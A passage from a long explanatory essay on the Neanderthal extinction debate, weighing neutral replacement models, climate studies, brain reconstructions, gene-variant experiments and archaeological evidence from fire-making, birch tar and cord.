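If immigrants make up a fraction χ of the tribe's breeding adults in each cycle, the share of the original Neanderthal copies left after j cycles is (1 − χ)^j. Suppose immigrants make up 2% and arrive once a century. Half the Neanderthal copies are gone after 34 cycles, or 3,400 years, and 90% after 11,400 years. Amadei and colleagues treat the process as complete when 99% of people have two Homo sapiens copies. By then only 0.5% of the copies are Neanderthal, which takes about 26,000 years in this example. For the process to take between 10,000 and 30,000 years,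 immigrants must make up between 0.8% and 8% of the tribe per cycle in their model. Once immigration stops, the Neanderthal share stays constant, and they suggest this explains the small amount in people today.

The model assumes that the gene makes no difference to survival and that the Homo sapiens population is so large that it never runs out of migrants. It also needs a lot of time, but regional estimates of the overlap in France and northern Spain are at most 2,900 years. For the replacement to finish in that time, immigrants would have to make up almost 9% of the tribe every 50 years, which is not a small inflow. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge the further problem that late Neanderthals had little Homo sapiens ancestry, and suggest that the known genomes come from unusually isolated groups.

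### Climate and habitat

A worsening climate could have driven the Neanderthals extinct by shrinking the area they could live in. Two recent reconstructions disagree about whether this was happening. Yaworsky, Nielsen and Nielsen (2024), in *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia*, matched 94 dated finds from 45 places with the climate of the time. Neanderthals seem to have done best where the temperature averaged about 8 °C and about 900 millimetres of rain and snow fell each year. The team then mapped where conditions were suitable in each millennium between 145,000 and 30,000 years ago. The suitable area was largest 121,000 years ago, in a warm period, and shrank gradually to its smallest about 31,000 years ago.

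Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, found no such decline. They used 123 Neanderthal sites and divided the time from 90,000 to 50,000 years ago into five periods. Land highly suitable for Neanderthals made up 2.2% of the study area in the earliest period and between 3.1% and 3.5% in each later period.

The dates explain part of the disagreement. Yaworsky and colleagues measure the decline from an unusually warm peak 30,000 years before the 2025 study begins, and Degioanni and colleagues stop 10,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared. But the studies also conflict for the periods they both cover. Degioanni and colleagues average the climate over periods of up to 14,000 years, which could hide short cold phases that the millennium-by-millennium maps show. Neither study shows that Neanderthals ran out of land, and nor do the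 habitat maps by Burke and colleagues, which extend past the extinction.

Neanderthals had survived earlier glacial periods, so something besides the cold must have been different this time. The climate may have changed more quickly, there may already have been fewer Neanderthals, or the difference may have been who could resettle the land. When cold emptied a region in earlier glacial periods, only other Neanderthals could move back in, but by 45,000 years ago Homo sapiens could move in too. In a neutral model, a harsh climate that killed bands of both species equally would speed up the replacement, because more territories would fall vacant.

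However, Shultz and colleagues argue that if the climate killed Neanderthals but spared Homo sapiens, the explanation amounts to saying that Homo sapiens was better suited to the new conditions.

### Whether a larger population is an advantage

Shultz and colleagues similarly object that the larger starting population and one-way migration in the neutral models are "undeclared proxies for a fitness advantage". Fitness in biology means success in leaving offspring, and a species usually becomes numerous by leaving more of them. If Neanderthal bands could compete on equal terms, some should have been able to settle in Africa.

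In Kolodny and Feldman's model, Homo sapiens usually replaces the Neanderthals even when bands migrate in both directions. But their argument requires Africa to have had more people, and they acknowledge that some archaeologists think much of Africa was thinly populated at the time.

A population can have an advantage in numbers even if its members are no fitter individually. Africa is bigger than Europe and had no ice sheets over its north, so it could have supported more bands even if each had the same chance of surviving as a Neanderthal band. But Homo sapiens could also have been more numerous because they hunted or planned better. Neutral models take the starting population sizes as given, so they can't rule out superior cognition as the reason for the difference.

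### Telling drift from an advantage

Shultz and colleagues note that Homo sapiens replaced Neanderthals, Denisovans and archaic populations in Africa. If Homo sapiens had a 50% chance of replacing each group, the chance of replacing all three would be 12.5%. That is weak evidence against drift, and it is weaker still if Homo sapiens had the larger population. If Homo sapiens made up 90% of the bands each time, the chance would be 73%.

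The course of the replacement could be more informative. In the simulations by Shultz and colleagues, drift moved the border back and forth, and Neanderthals often spent long periods deep in Homo sapiens territory before they disappeared. This hardly ever happened when Homo sapiens won 55% of the contests. Nobody has found Neanderthal bones or tools in Africa, so Shultz and colleagues conclude that Homo sapiens had an advantage.

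The Levant is a better place to look for such reversals, and Neanderthals did come to live in places there where Homo sapiens had lived before. Shultz and colleagues exclude this episode, arguing that Homo sapiens may have gained its advantage later. That is possible, but the exclusion also removes the best evidence against their conclusion. If Slimak is right about Grotte Mandrin, Homo sapiens came and went in France as well. But a few failed pioneer groups don't show that drift caused the replacement either.

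A steady advance in the last few thousand years of the replacement doesn't prove that Homo sapiens had an advantage either. Many of Kolodny and Feldman's simulated replacements also look steady near the end, because a population that is about to take over by luck must be gaining ground. Kolodny and Feldman suggest looking for a time when Homo sapiens made up a substantial part of Europe's population and then declined sharply, which sometimes happens under drift but almost never under a strong advantage. Archaeologists can't yet do this because they would need to estimate how many people of each species lived in Europe at different times, and they have too few bones and too many tools of disputed origin.

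## Whether brains and genes show a difference in cognition

If Homo sapiens inherited better mental abilities than Neanderthals did, the difference had a physical basis in the brain and in the genes that build it. Skulls and genomes are more direct evidence of inherited differences than tools, which also depend on what people had learned. But researchers barely understand how the size of a brain region or a change in one gene affects thinking, even in living people, whose abilities psychologists can test.

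### What an endocast can show

No Neanderthal brain survives, so researchers study endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the skull. They now usually build these on a computer from scans of the skull. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) calls endocasts the most direct evidence about the brains of extinct species.

An endocast of a well-preserved skull gives the brain's outer shape and approximate size. It can't show how many nerve cells the brain had, how they were connected, or what its deeper structures looked like. Even the regions on the surface are hard to tell apart, because the brain's folds leave only faint marks on the bone. According to *Language, Paleoneurology, and the Fronto-Parietal System*, researchers can't map the parts of a fossil's parietal lobe (the upper back part of the brain) in any detail.

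The shape of the braincase also depends partly on the rest of the skull. Homo sapiens has larger parietal lobes than Neanderthals had, and *Cognitive Archeology and the Attentional System* notes that skull architecture may explain some of this difference, though it cites evidence that the surface of the brain itself expanded. Burial can also distort a skull. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* describes a 400,000-year-old skull from Ceprano, Italy, whose parietal region looks too wide because the ground compressed its right side.

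### Rounder braincases

The clearest difference between Neanderthal and Homo sapiens endocasts is that those of Homo sapiens are rounder. In 2018, Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared Homo sapiens endocasts from the past 300,000 years. The oldest, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, were already about as large as those of living people, but long and low. The shape gradually became rounder and reached its present range sometime between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

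These dates give some support to Klein's claim that the brain changed late, but he argued for a sudden change and the endocasts show a gradual one. A rounder brain also doesn't necessarily work better. Those who think the shape matters point out that most of the difference between the species arises in the first year after birth, when the brain is growing fast and forming many of its connections. If Neanderthal brains grew differently in that year, they may also have been connected differently, but an endocast can't confirm this.

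The roundness may not have evolved because it was useful. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* compared several models of how braincases changed over time. In both lineages, the model that best fitted the main change in shape was a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go one way as the other. For the Neanderthal lineage, this model had 93% of the statistical support. Genetic drift would produce that pattern, but so would natural selection if it kept changing direction.

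Living people carry different pieces of Neanderthal DNA, so a team led by Gunz looked for pieces associated with a less round brain. The team found them on chromosomes 1 and 18, with effects so slight that detecting them took scans of several thousand people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018). Lab Manager's *Neandertal Genes Give Clues to Human Brain Evolution* reports that one piece slightly lowers the activity of the gene UBR4 in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. The other slightly raises the activity of PHLPP1 in the cerebellum, which would be expected to reduce the insulation around nerve fibres there. Both structures help to control movement, and the putamen also contributes to memory, attention and planning.

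Similarly, *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* reports that people with more Neanderthal-derived variants tend to have a deeper fold in one part of the right parietal lobe. These findings show that some Neanderthal variants still affect the brain's anatomy, but not that carriers think differently. They also cover only a small part of the difference between the species, since every living person's braincase is clearly different from a Neanderthal's.

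### The size of the cerebellum

In *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018) went beyond outer shape and estimated the size of each brain region in four Neanderthals and four early Homo sapiens. They combined MRI scans of 1,185 living people into an average brain inside an average endocast. They then calculated how that endocast would have to stretch and shrink to match each fossil skull's endocast, and applied the same changes to the brain inside it.

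The largest difference was in the cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain, which helps to coordinate movement and also plays a part in language and memory. It was smaller in Neanderthals relative to the cerebrum, the main part of the brain. The ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum averaged 0.127 in Neanderthals, 0.135 in early Homo sapiens and 0.136 in living people. The individual skulls overlap more than these averages suggest:

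| Skull | Cerebrum (cc) | Cerebellum (cc) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 (Neanderthal) | 1,304 | 182 | 0.140 |
| La Ferrassie 1 (Neanderthal) | 1,268 | 166 | 0.131 |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 (Neanderthal) | 1,159 | 140 | 0.121 |
| Forbes' Quarry 1 (Neanderthal) | 912 | 106 | 0.116 |
| Skhul 5 (Homo sapiens) | 1,053 | 146 | 0.139 |
| Qafzeh 9 (Homo sapiens) | 1,075 | 147 | 0.137 |
| Mladeč 1 (Homo sapiens) | 1,205 | 165 | 0.137 |
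| Cro-Magnon 1 (Homo sapiens) | 1,208 | 156 | 0.129 |

Amud 1, a Neanderthal, has the highest ratio of the eight skulls, and La Ferrassie 1, another Neanderthal, has a higher ratio than Cro-Magnon 1. The four Neanderthal skulls are also not fully independent of each other. The base of the La Chapelle-aux-Saints skull is damaged near the cerebellum, so Kochiyama and colleagues filled it in from Forbes' Quarry 1. These two skulls, which have the lowest ratios, therefore share some of their shape. The team then used the repaired skull to restore missing parts of the others.

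The Neanderthal cerebellum averaged 149 cc, the same as in living people. Its ratio to the cerebrum was lower only because the Neanderthal cerebrum was larger. This complicates Kochiyama and colleagues' explanation of why size matters, which is that the cerebellum consists of many nearly identical processing units, so a larger one can process more. By that reasoning, a Neanderthal cerebellum had about as much capacity as ours, unless a larger cerebrum also needs a larger cerebellum.

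Kochiyama and colleagues tested whether the size of the cerebellum is linked to cognitive ability, using scans and test scores from 1,095 living people. After allowing for head size, age and sex, people with a larger cerebellum did slightly better on tests of attention and inhibition, mental flexibility, language, working memory and memory for events, but not on tests of processing speed. The links are weak, and the strongest is with attention and inhibition. The published statistics imply a correlation there of about 0.13, so the size of the cerebellum accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores between people. For working memory the correlation is about 0.09.

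The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the cerebellum seems to coordinate other parts of the brain and put their computations in the right order. He thinks that this role is almost certainly crucial to higher thinking, but that the study overstates how directly the cerebellum takes part in it.

Kochiyama and colleagues also found that the right half of the Neanderthal cerebellum was smaller than the left. The right half connects to the left front of the cerebrum, which is important for language, so they suggest that Neanderthals may have had weaker language abilities. They warn, however, that damage to the fossils could have caused the asymmetry.

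The method works well on living people. When Kochiyama and colleagues estimated living people's brains from their endocasts alone, the surfaces were off by an average of 1.8 millimetres. They also predicted bonobo brains from chimpanzee brains almost as accurately, although those two species separated much longer ago than Neanderthals and Homo sapiens did. But nobody can run this check on a Neanderthal. Every reconstructed Neanderthal brain is the average brain of living people in a different shape, so if Neanderthal brains were arranged differently inside, the reconstruction would not show it.

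Researchers don't agree on which other regions differed. Kochiyama and colleagues found no difference in the frontal regions, which people use in planning. But Gunz's team used endocast shape and found that parts of the prefrontal area were also relatively larger in Homo sapiens.

### Larger eyes and the visual cortex

In 2013, Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar argued that Neanderthals used more of their brains for seeing than Homo sapiens did. Their larger eye sockets suggest larger eyes, which need a larger visual area at the back of the brain. Their heavier bodies would also have needed more brain tissue to control them. Since the two species' brains were about the same size, Neanderthals would have had less left for everything else. *Possible functional links among brain- and skull-related genes selected in modern humans* summarises the proposed trade-off as better sight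 in Europe's long, dark nights at the expense of higher-level thinking. Pearce, Stringer and Dunbar inferred that Neanderthals could keep track of fewer relationships and so lived in smaller groups. If they were right, the advantage Homo sapiens had from living in larger groups would have come from an inherited mental difference.

National Geographic called the eye-socket method "somewhat controversial". Socket size is an indirect measure of eye size, and Neanderthals had larger faces in general. The reconstructions by Kochiyama and colleagues give the argument some support, because the occipital region, which handles vision, was larger in Neanderthals than in early Homo sapiens. But a larger visual area doesn't show that the remaining tissue was too little for any particular task. Pearce and Dunbar had earlier reported that living people from high latitudes also have larger eye sockets than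 people from the tropics, and they did not conclude that people from high latitudes had weaker social abilities.

### The comparison with living populations

Brains also vary among living people, so a difference between two species means little unless it is large compared with that variation. In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) applied the stretching method to MRI scans from the United States and China and compared the average size of 13 brain regions. In nine of the 13, the American and Chinese averages differed by more than the reported averages for Neanderthals and early Homo sapiens did.

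Earlier work had also found average differences in brain shape between living populations. *Comparison of the brain development trajectory between Chinese and U.S. children* describes an average brain from scans of 56 Chinese men that was 5% shorter, 6% wider and 11% lower than a standard average brain from North America. Researchers don't treat such differences as signs that one population thinks better than the other. ScienceAlert's *Brain scans reveal a surprise about Neanderthal intelligence* quotes Schoenemann and colleagues' argument that if such differences aren't evidence of lesser ability in living people, they aren't evidence of it in Neanderthals either.

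Press reports differ on how many people the study included. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* gives 100 Han Chinese and 100 Americans of European ancestry, while GB News' *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans* gives 200 people of European descent. The discrepancy matters little for the comparison with Neanderthals, because the small number of fossils creates far more uncertainty. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations with 100 people in each group, 0.10 with 200 in each, and about 0.7 with four fossils in each.

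Counting regions also can't settle the argument about the cerebellum, because a difference in one important region could matter even if the other 12 were alike. Schoenemann and colleagues therefore estimate that the anatomy would predict a difference in ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations.

If a brain measurement has a correlation r with a test score, and two groups differ by D standard deviations in that measurement, the expected difference in score is r × D standard deviations. In the figures from Kochiyama and colleagues, the cerebellum ratio differs by 0.008 between Neanderthals and early Homo sapiens, and its standard deviation among living people is 0.005, so D is about 1.6. Multiplying by the correlations above gives an expected difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in attention and inhibition and 0.14 in working memory. This is only a rough check of the estimate, because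 the correlations are for a slightly different measure of the cerebellum, but the differences are about the same size.

### What 0.14 standard deviations means

If Homo sapiens scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than Neanderthals on some ability, and scores followed a normal distribution with the same spread in both species, the averages would be about two points apart on an IQ-type scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. A randomly chosen Homo sapiens would score above a randomly chosen Neanderthal 54% of the time.

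The difference is more noticeable at the extremes. About one Neanderthal in 740 would score more than three standard deviations above the Neanderthal average, compared with about one Homo sapiens in 470, or 1.6 times as many. In populations of 5,000 each, that would be about 7 Neanderthals and 11 Homo sapiens.

| Difference in averages (standard deviations) | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above one of the lower | Ratio of people above the three-standard-deviation mark |
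|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 54% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 61% | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 10.3 |

The ratio at the extremes could matter if a population depends on a few exceptional people, as in Henrich's model, where everyone copies the best expert. But a population could have the same advantage in exceptional people by being 1.6 times as large, with no difference in average ability.

Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 reconstruction, accepts that any gap was small, but argues in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. That depends on how much the difference affected births and deaths, which brain scans can't measure.

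### Whether weak links can show equality

The figure of 0.14 is an estimate of how much ability the visible anatomy predicts, not an upper limit on how much the two species could have differed. If the size of the cerebellum explains less than 2% of the variation in attention among living people, the rest has other causes, including the finer structure of the brain and people's upbringing. Two species could have brain regions of identical size and still differ in how their nerve cells connect.

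Even the part of the cognitive difference that anatomy predicts is uncertain, because only four skulls from each group were measured. With so few skulls, a measured anatomical difference of 1.6 standard deviations is compatible with a true difference of about 0.2 to 3. If the correlation between anatomy and attention is 0.13, the predicted difference in attention is between 0.03 and 0.4 standard deviations.

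Correlations found among living people also may not hold for Neanderthals. A larger cerebellum may go with slightly better attention among people whose brains are otherwise alike, but we cannot infer from this what a different size meant in a brain that had evolved separately for half a million years. This problem affects the 2018 and 2026 studies equally, since both rely on such correlations.

Schoenemann and colleagues make a good case that the skulls are not evidence for a meaningful difference in ability, but they don't show that the abilities were equal. Schoenemann describes the method as far from perfect and the findings as provisional, though he doubts that anyone would notice a difference if Neanderthals were alive today. He and his colleagues are less cautious about the cause of the replacement. In a passage quoted by Live Science, they conclude that the evidence "strongly points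 to demography and genetic swamping", meaning that a much larger population absorbed the Neanderthals. Brain measurements can make superior cognition a less likely explanation, but the case for absorption needs separate evidence about population sizes and interbreeding.

Wynn and Coolidge, with Karenleigh Overmann, had made a different objection to claims that Neanderthals were just like us. In *The false dichotomy* (2015), they argue that scholars wrongly assume Neanderthal minds must have been either identical to ours or inferior. The two species could instead have thought differently, in ways that natural selection could act on. A Neanderthal brain with more tissue for vision and less in the parietal lobes would fit this view.

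### Three gene variants

Researchers can use Neanderthal genomes to look for differences that cannot be seen in skulls. Most proteins are identical in Neanderthals and living people, but about a hundred contain a change that nearly all living people share and Neanderthals lacked. To test the effects of a change, researchers can put the Neanderthal version of a gene into human cells or the modern version into animals. Three of these changes have received the most attention as possible influences on the brain.

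In nearly all living people, the protein TKTL1 has the amino acid arginine where the Neanderthal version had lysine. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues added each version to the developing brains of mice and ferrets. Only the modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, cells that produce neurons for the outer layer of the brain. In organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from human stem cells, the Neanderthal version led to fewer basal radial glia and fewer neurons. The team concluded that Homo sapiens probably produced more neurons in the front of the brain than Neanderthals did.

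Roberto Herai and colleagues objected that some living people carry the older version without any obvious effect. Pinson, Maricic and Zeberg (2023), in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, replied that this was already known and that only a low percentage of people carry it. They said their experiments showed an effect on the production of neurons, and that whether this has further consequences is a separate question. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it leaves open whether the older version affected cognition, which is what matters for explaining the replacement. If the older version greatly reduced people's abilities, its living carriers should show it. A small effect could still have escaped notice, since nobody seems to have compared carriers' abilities with other people's in a large enough sample.

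The NOVA1 protein helps control how nerve cells edit the instructions copied from many other genes. Neanderthals had the amino acid isoleucine where nearly all living people have valine. In 2021, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues put the Neanderthal version into human stem cells and grew organoids from them. These organoids were smaller and rougher than those with the modern version, and differed in their connections and electrical activity. Tomislav Maricic and colleagues argued that the gene editing had accidentally damaged NOVA1 in the cells, and they did not find the same effects in cells they had edited themselves. Muotri's team stood by its findings.

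In a later experiment, published in 2025, Robert Darnell's laboratory at Rockefeller University used mice instead of organoids, giving them the modern human version of NOVA1. Their pups made different calls when separated from their mothers, and adult males made different calls to females. This suggests that the change can affect vocal behaviour, but mouse calls are very different from speech, and the altered calls were not necessarily better.

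The enzyme **ADSL** helps cells make purines, which they need for DNA and energy. A change from alanine to valine makes the modern human version less stable, and so less active. In 2025, Xiang-Chun Ju, Svante Pääbo and colleagues reported an experiment on mice with the equivalent change. When thirsty mice had to compete for water, females with the change got to it more often than other females, but males showed no such effect. This could reflect better learning, stronger motivation or a difference in thirst. The change is also hard to see simply as an improvement, because people with too little ADSL activity can have seizures and intellectual disability.

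All three experiments change only one gene. This works well for finding out what a gene does, but it is a poor way to compare two species, since most mental and anatomical traits depend on many variants with small effects. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology says this is true even of the brain's roundness. Neanderthals also had variants of their own, some of which could have offset any disadvantage.

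*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants across the genome, and divided it according to when each part of the genome evolved. One category was DNA that distinguishes modern humans from Neanderthals. The most striking result came from a different category, regions that changed unusually fast in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage. These regions make up less than 0.1% of the genome but were linked to several measures of language, most strongly to how well people repeated sentences.

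Most of the time since the split from chimpanzees had passed before the Neanderthal lineage branched off, so Neanderthals would have shared much of this inheritance. Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals* also mentions research suggesting that Neanderthals had the genetic capacity for complex language. But we can't use a polygenic score to determine how well a Neanderthal spoke, because it predicts only a small part of the variation even among the people it was designed for. The genome-wide score had a correlation of 0.22 with the sentence-repetition measure, so it explained about 5% of the variation.

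### Where Neanderthal DNA is missing

Some long stretches of the genome, called deserts, contain almost no Neanderthal DNA in anyone alive today. One of the largest, on chromosome 7, includes FOXP2, the speech gene in Klein's argument. People who inherited the Neanderthal version of such a region may have thought or spoken less well and had fewer children, but the deserts alone don't show this.

However, most of the Neanderthal genome is missing from living people. Different people carry different pieces, and according to the Max Planck Institute, all these pieces together cover only about 40% of it. Much of the rest could have disappeared by chance, because a piece carried by only a few people is lost if none of their descendants inherits it. The largest deserts are so long that chance is an unlikely explanation, so natural selection probably removed the Neanderthal DNA there. But this could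 have happened for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with thinking.

Neanderthals had lived in small populations and accumulated many slightly harmful mutations, which would have put their DNA at a disadvantage in the larger Homo sapiens population. Some Neanderthal genes may also have worked well in Neanderthals but badly alongside Homo sapiens genes. Genes that affect fertility are a likely example, because Neanderthal DNA is especially scarce on the X chromosome and near genes that are active in the testes. This pattern would result if sons of mixed parentage were often less fertile.

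Mating patterns could also explain part of the shortage of Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome. Live Science mentions a study that found that most mixed couples were Neanderthal men and Homo sapiens women. Fathers pass their X chromosome only to daughters, so if every mixed couple had a Neanderthal father, a third of their children's X chromosomes would be Neanderthal, compared with half of their other chromosomes. The X chromosome would then have had less Neanderthal DNA even before selection had any effect.

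When selection removes a harmful gene, it also removes the DNA around it. The Neanderthal segments were still long in the first generations after interbreeding, so selection against a single gene could have removed millions of letters of DNA. FOXP2 may be in a region with almost no Neanderthal DNA only because it lies near a harmful gene. Neanderthals had the same version of the FOXP2 protein as modern humans, so if selection acted against FOXP2 itself, the harmful difference must have been in how cells control the gene.

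Versions from the Homo sapiens lineage replaced the Neanderthals' original Y chromosome and mitochondrial DNA, but this can be explained without a difference in intelligence. Some regions of the modern human genome, called deserts, contain almost no Neanderthal DNA. To link a desert to cognition, geneticists would have to identify which gene in it selection acted on and show that the Neanderthal version affected cognitive ability rather than fertility or health.

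## What Neanderthal tools, fire and art show about cognition

Archaeologists who find a well-made spear know that somebody was able to make it, but they can't conclude from a lack of spears that nobody could. People may have left no trace of a skill because they had no use for it, because there were few of them, or because what they made has rotted.

A lack of evidence for a behaviour at a site doesn't show that the people there were incapable of it. In *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof*, Riehl, Karakaya and colleagues (2024) report 18,697 wild wheat spikelets from a cave in Iran, in layers 72,000 to 81,000 years old. The cave has no human bones, but they assume that Neanderthals gathered the wheat, because Neanderthal remains accompany similar tools elsewhere in the region. Homo sapiens could surely have gathered it too, but the much later layers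 attributed to them contain none, probably because the climate had changed and wheat no longer grew nearby.

Failing to find a kind of object is stronger evidence that people didn't make it if the object is durable and archaeologists have searched many sites. Suppose one site in 100 would still contain a certain kind of object if people had made it. Archaeologists would have a 61% chance of finding none in 50 sites, but only a 5% chance of finding none in 300. Carved ivory lasts far better than string, so a lack of Neanderthal carvings is stronger evidence than a lack of Neanderthal string.

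Finds can also be weaker evidence of cognition than they seem. People may have found a technique by accident or learned it without understanding it, and researchers often have to guess which species made an object. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* adds that scholars tend to presume Homo sapiens capable until proven incapable, but Neanderthals incapable until proven capable.

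### Eleven explanations under review

In *Neandertal Demise*, Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks tried to judge Neanderthals and Homo sapiens by the same standard. They reviewed 11 published explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. In most, the cause is a Neanderthal shortcoming in language, innovation, hunting, weapons, diet, trapping, social networks or glue-making. In the others, it is a larger incoming population, a cold period or the eruption of the Toba volcano. Villa and Roebroeks compared Neanderthals only with Homo sapiens who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, because later people had had more time to build up techniques. They found that none of the 11 explanations had adequate archaeological support.

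One claim is that Neanderthals made the same tools for 200,000 years while Homo sapiens kept inventing new ones. It relied on two South African toolmaking traditions, the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort, that seemed to have lasted less than 10,000 years each. Newer but disputed dates from one site, Diepkloof, suggest the Howiesons Poort lasted from about 105,000 to 52,500 years ago. The tradition that followed it lasted some 20,000 years. In Europe, three regional Neanderthal traditions lasted about 30,000 years each, so the pace of change was not obviously different between the two groups.

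Villa and Roebroeks's 2014 review is better at countering evidence that Neanderthals were inferior than at showing that the two populations were equal. It discusses the idea that Homo sapiens developed bows and spear-throwers in South Africa more than 60,000 years ago, and that these weapons later gave them an advantage over Neanderthals. Villa and Roebroeks allow that this may be correct, but find no solid archaeological evidence for it. The record is too thin to rule out a difference, though, and archaeologists have learned a good deal since the review was published.

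### Making fire

The earliest evidence of fire-making comes from Barnham in Suffolk, England. A team led by the British Museum found a patch of baked clay, flint handaxes cracked by intense heat, and two fragments of iron pyrite there, all about 400,000 years old (PBS, 2025). Pyrite gives off sparks when struck with flint. The archaeologist Nick Ashton has found no pyrite elsewhere in 36 years of fieldwork in the area (Metcalfe, 2025). If people carried it to the site, they presumably knew it could be used to make fire.

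In the Natural History Museum's *Groundbreaking discovery shows humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier*, Chris Stringer infers that the fire-makers were "probably early Neanderthals" because fossils of about that age from Swanscombe in Kent and Atapuerca in Spain have early Neanderthal features. According to Gizmodo, the archaeologist Ségolène Vandevelde notes that neither the pyrite nor the handaxes bear direct signs of fire-lighting. Dennis Sandgathe accepts the find but told Scientific American that he thinks people discovered fire-making and forgot it many times. If he is right, Neanderthals had the cognitive ability all along, even when they did not know how to make fire.

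The next evidence is some 350,000 years younger and comes from Neanderthal handaxes found in France, about 50,000 years old. Sorensen and colleagues (2018), in *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, struck pyrite against replica handaxes and found that the marks matched those on the originals. *Use it or lose it* (2025) objects that the originals carry no pyrite, that Sorensen and colleagues did not properly examine other causes of the marks, and that the person who made the experimental marks knew what result the study needed. The lack of blinding is a real flaw, but the missing pyrite is a weak objection, because pyrite crumbles in humid air and the oldest tools with clear traces of it are from the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers.

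Fire-making tools are also scarce among the Homo sapiens of Upper Palaeolithic Europe, but archaeologists don't usually suggest that those people couldn't make fire. Some Neanderthals managed fire well. *Neandertal Cold Adaptation* (2025) describes hearths at Abric Romaní in Catalonia with underground channels dug to supply them with air. Neanderthals presumably built them.

### Glue from birch bark

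Neanderthals stuck stone tools to handles with tar made by heating birch bark. The oldest known pieces, from Campitello in Italy, are about 200,000 years old. Archaeologists long treated the tar as proof of complex thinking, because they believed it forms only when the maker keeps air away from the bark. In 2019, Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed that it also condenses on a stone beside burning bark, which can happen by accident. How much planning the tar required therefore depends on how Neanderthals made it.

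| Method | What the maker does | Planning it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Condensation | Burns bark beside an upright stone and scrapes off the tar | Very little; the tar forms in plain view |
| Cobble groove | Burns bark in a channel lined with flat cobbles, then scrapes them | A little; the channel comes first |
| Buried roll | Covers a roll of bark with earth and embers, then digs it out | More; the tar forms out of sight |
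| Pit roll | Stands a roll in a pit over a bark cup and heaps embers on top | More; the maker sets up the cup, roll and fire in advance |
| Raised structure | Puts a roll on twigs and pebbles over a pit, seals it under a mud dome and burns a fire around it for hours | Most; the maker can't check or correct the process |

Schmidt, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals*, made 61 batches of tar by these five methods and compared them with two lumps from Königsaue in Germany. The lumps weigh 1.35 and 0.83 grams and are between 45,000 and 80,000 years old. The test depends on suberin, a polymer in birch bark. Tar from bark heated under cover drips down and carries suberin with it, whereas tar from bark burned in the open rises as vapour and leaves nearly all the suberin behind. Both Königsaue lumps and all 30 covered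 batches had a clear suberin signal in infrared light, while the 31 open batches had a very weak signal or none.

Other chemical tests have been less successful. Kozowyk, Baron and Langejans (*Identifying Palaeolithic birch tar production techniques*, 2023) tried the markers that archaeologists use for tar made in pottery. One of them, behenic acid, is supposed to indicate tar that dripped into a separate pot, but they also found it in tar scraped from stones. Schmidt and colleagues had not relied on those markers, so this does not refute their suberin result. But the suberin test has so far been based on one team's batches of tar and two ancient lumps.

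Researchers have also tried to measure the mental effort of tar-making by counting its steps. *Scaling Palaeolithic tar production processes exponentially increases behavioural complexity* (2023) argues that larger-scale production is much more demanding, and rates condensation on three stones at once as about 120 times as complex as on one. Schmidt and Tennie (2024), in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology*, reply that the analyst decides what counts as a step. In one of their trials with three stones, the flames went out eight times without causing problems, and two beginners succeeded at their first attempt. The reply is convincing because the count rates an easy task as extremely hard, so it does not measure difficulty.

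The covered methods resemble the snare in Wynn and Coolidge's argument. The maker has to set everything up, wait without seeing what is happening, and work out what to change if the result is poor. This is good evidence that at least one Neanderthal could plan this way, although others could have followed the recipe from practice alone. Schmidt and colleagues also infer that Neanderthals had cumulative culture, because probably nobody invented an underground method without first knowing a simpler one. This is plausible, but they have not yet shown that earlier Neanderthals used the simpler one, a question the Campitello tar might settle.

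Archaeologists have not found birch tar at any Palaeolithic site of Homo sapiens. By about 70,000 years ago, people in South Africa were making a different glue. Experiments suggest it was a mixture of plant gum, beeswax and powdered ochre that had to be dried carefully by a fire. The two glues are hard to rank as evidence of cognition, and each population used the materials available nearby.

### A piece of string

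In 2020, *Direct evidence of Neanderthal fibre technology and its cognitive and behavioral implications* reported a scrap of cord stuck to a stone tool from the Abri du Maras, a rock shelter in France. Its maker had twisted three strands of inner bark together. *The invisible plant technology of Prehistoric Southeast Asia* dates the cord to roughly 46,000 to 52,000 years ago, so it was probably made before Homo sapiens settled permanently in Europe.

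According to the 2020 study, three-ply cord implies that Neanderthals had a mathematical understanding of pairs, sets and numbers. This goes too far, because a child can learn to plait without any idea of sets. The cord is better evidence of the equipment Neanderthals could have made, since cord is the main material for nets, bags and snares, although none of these survive.

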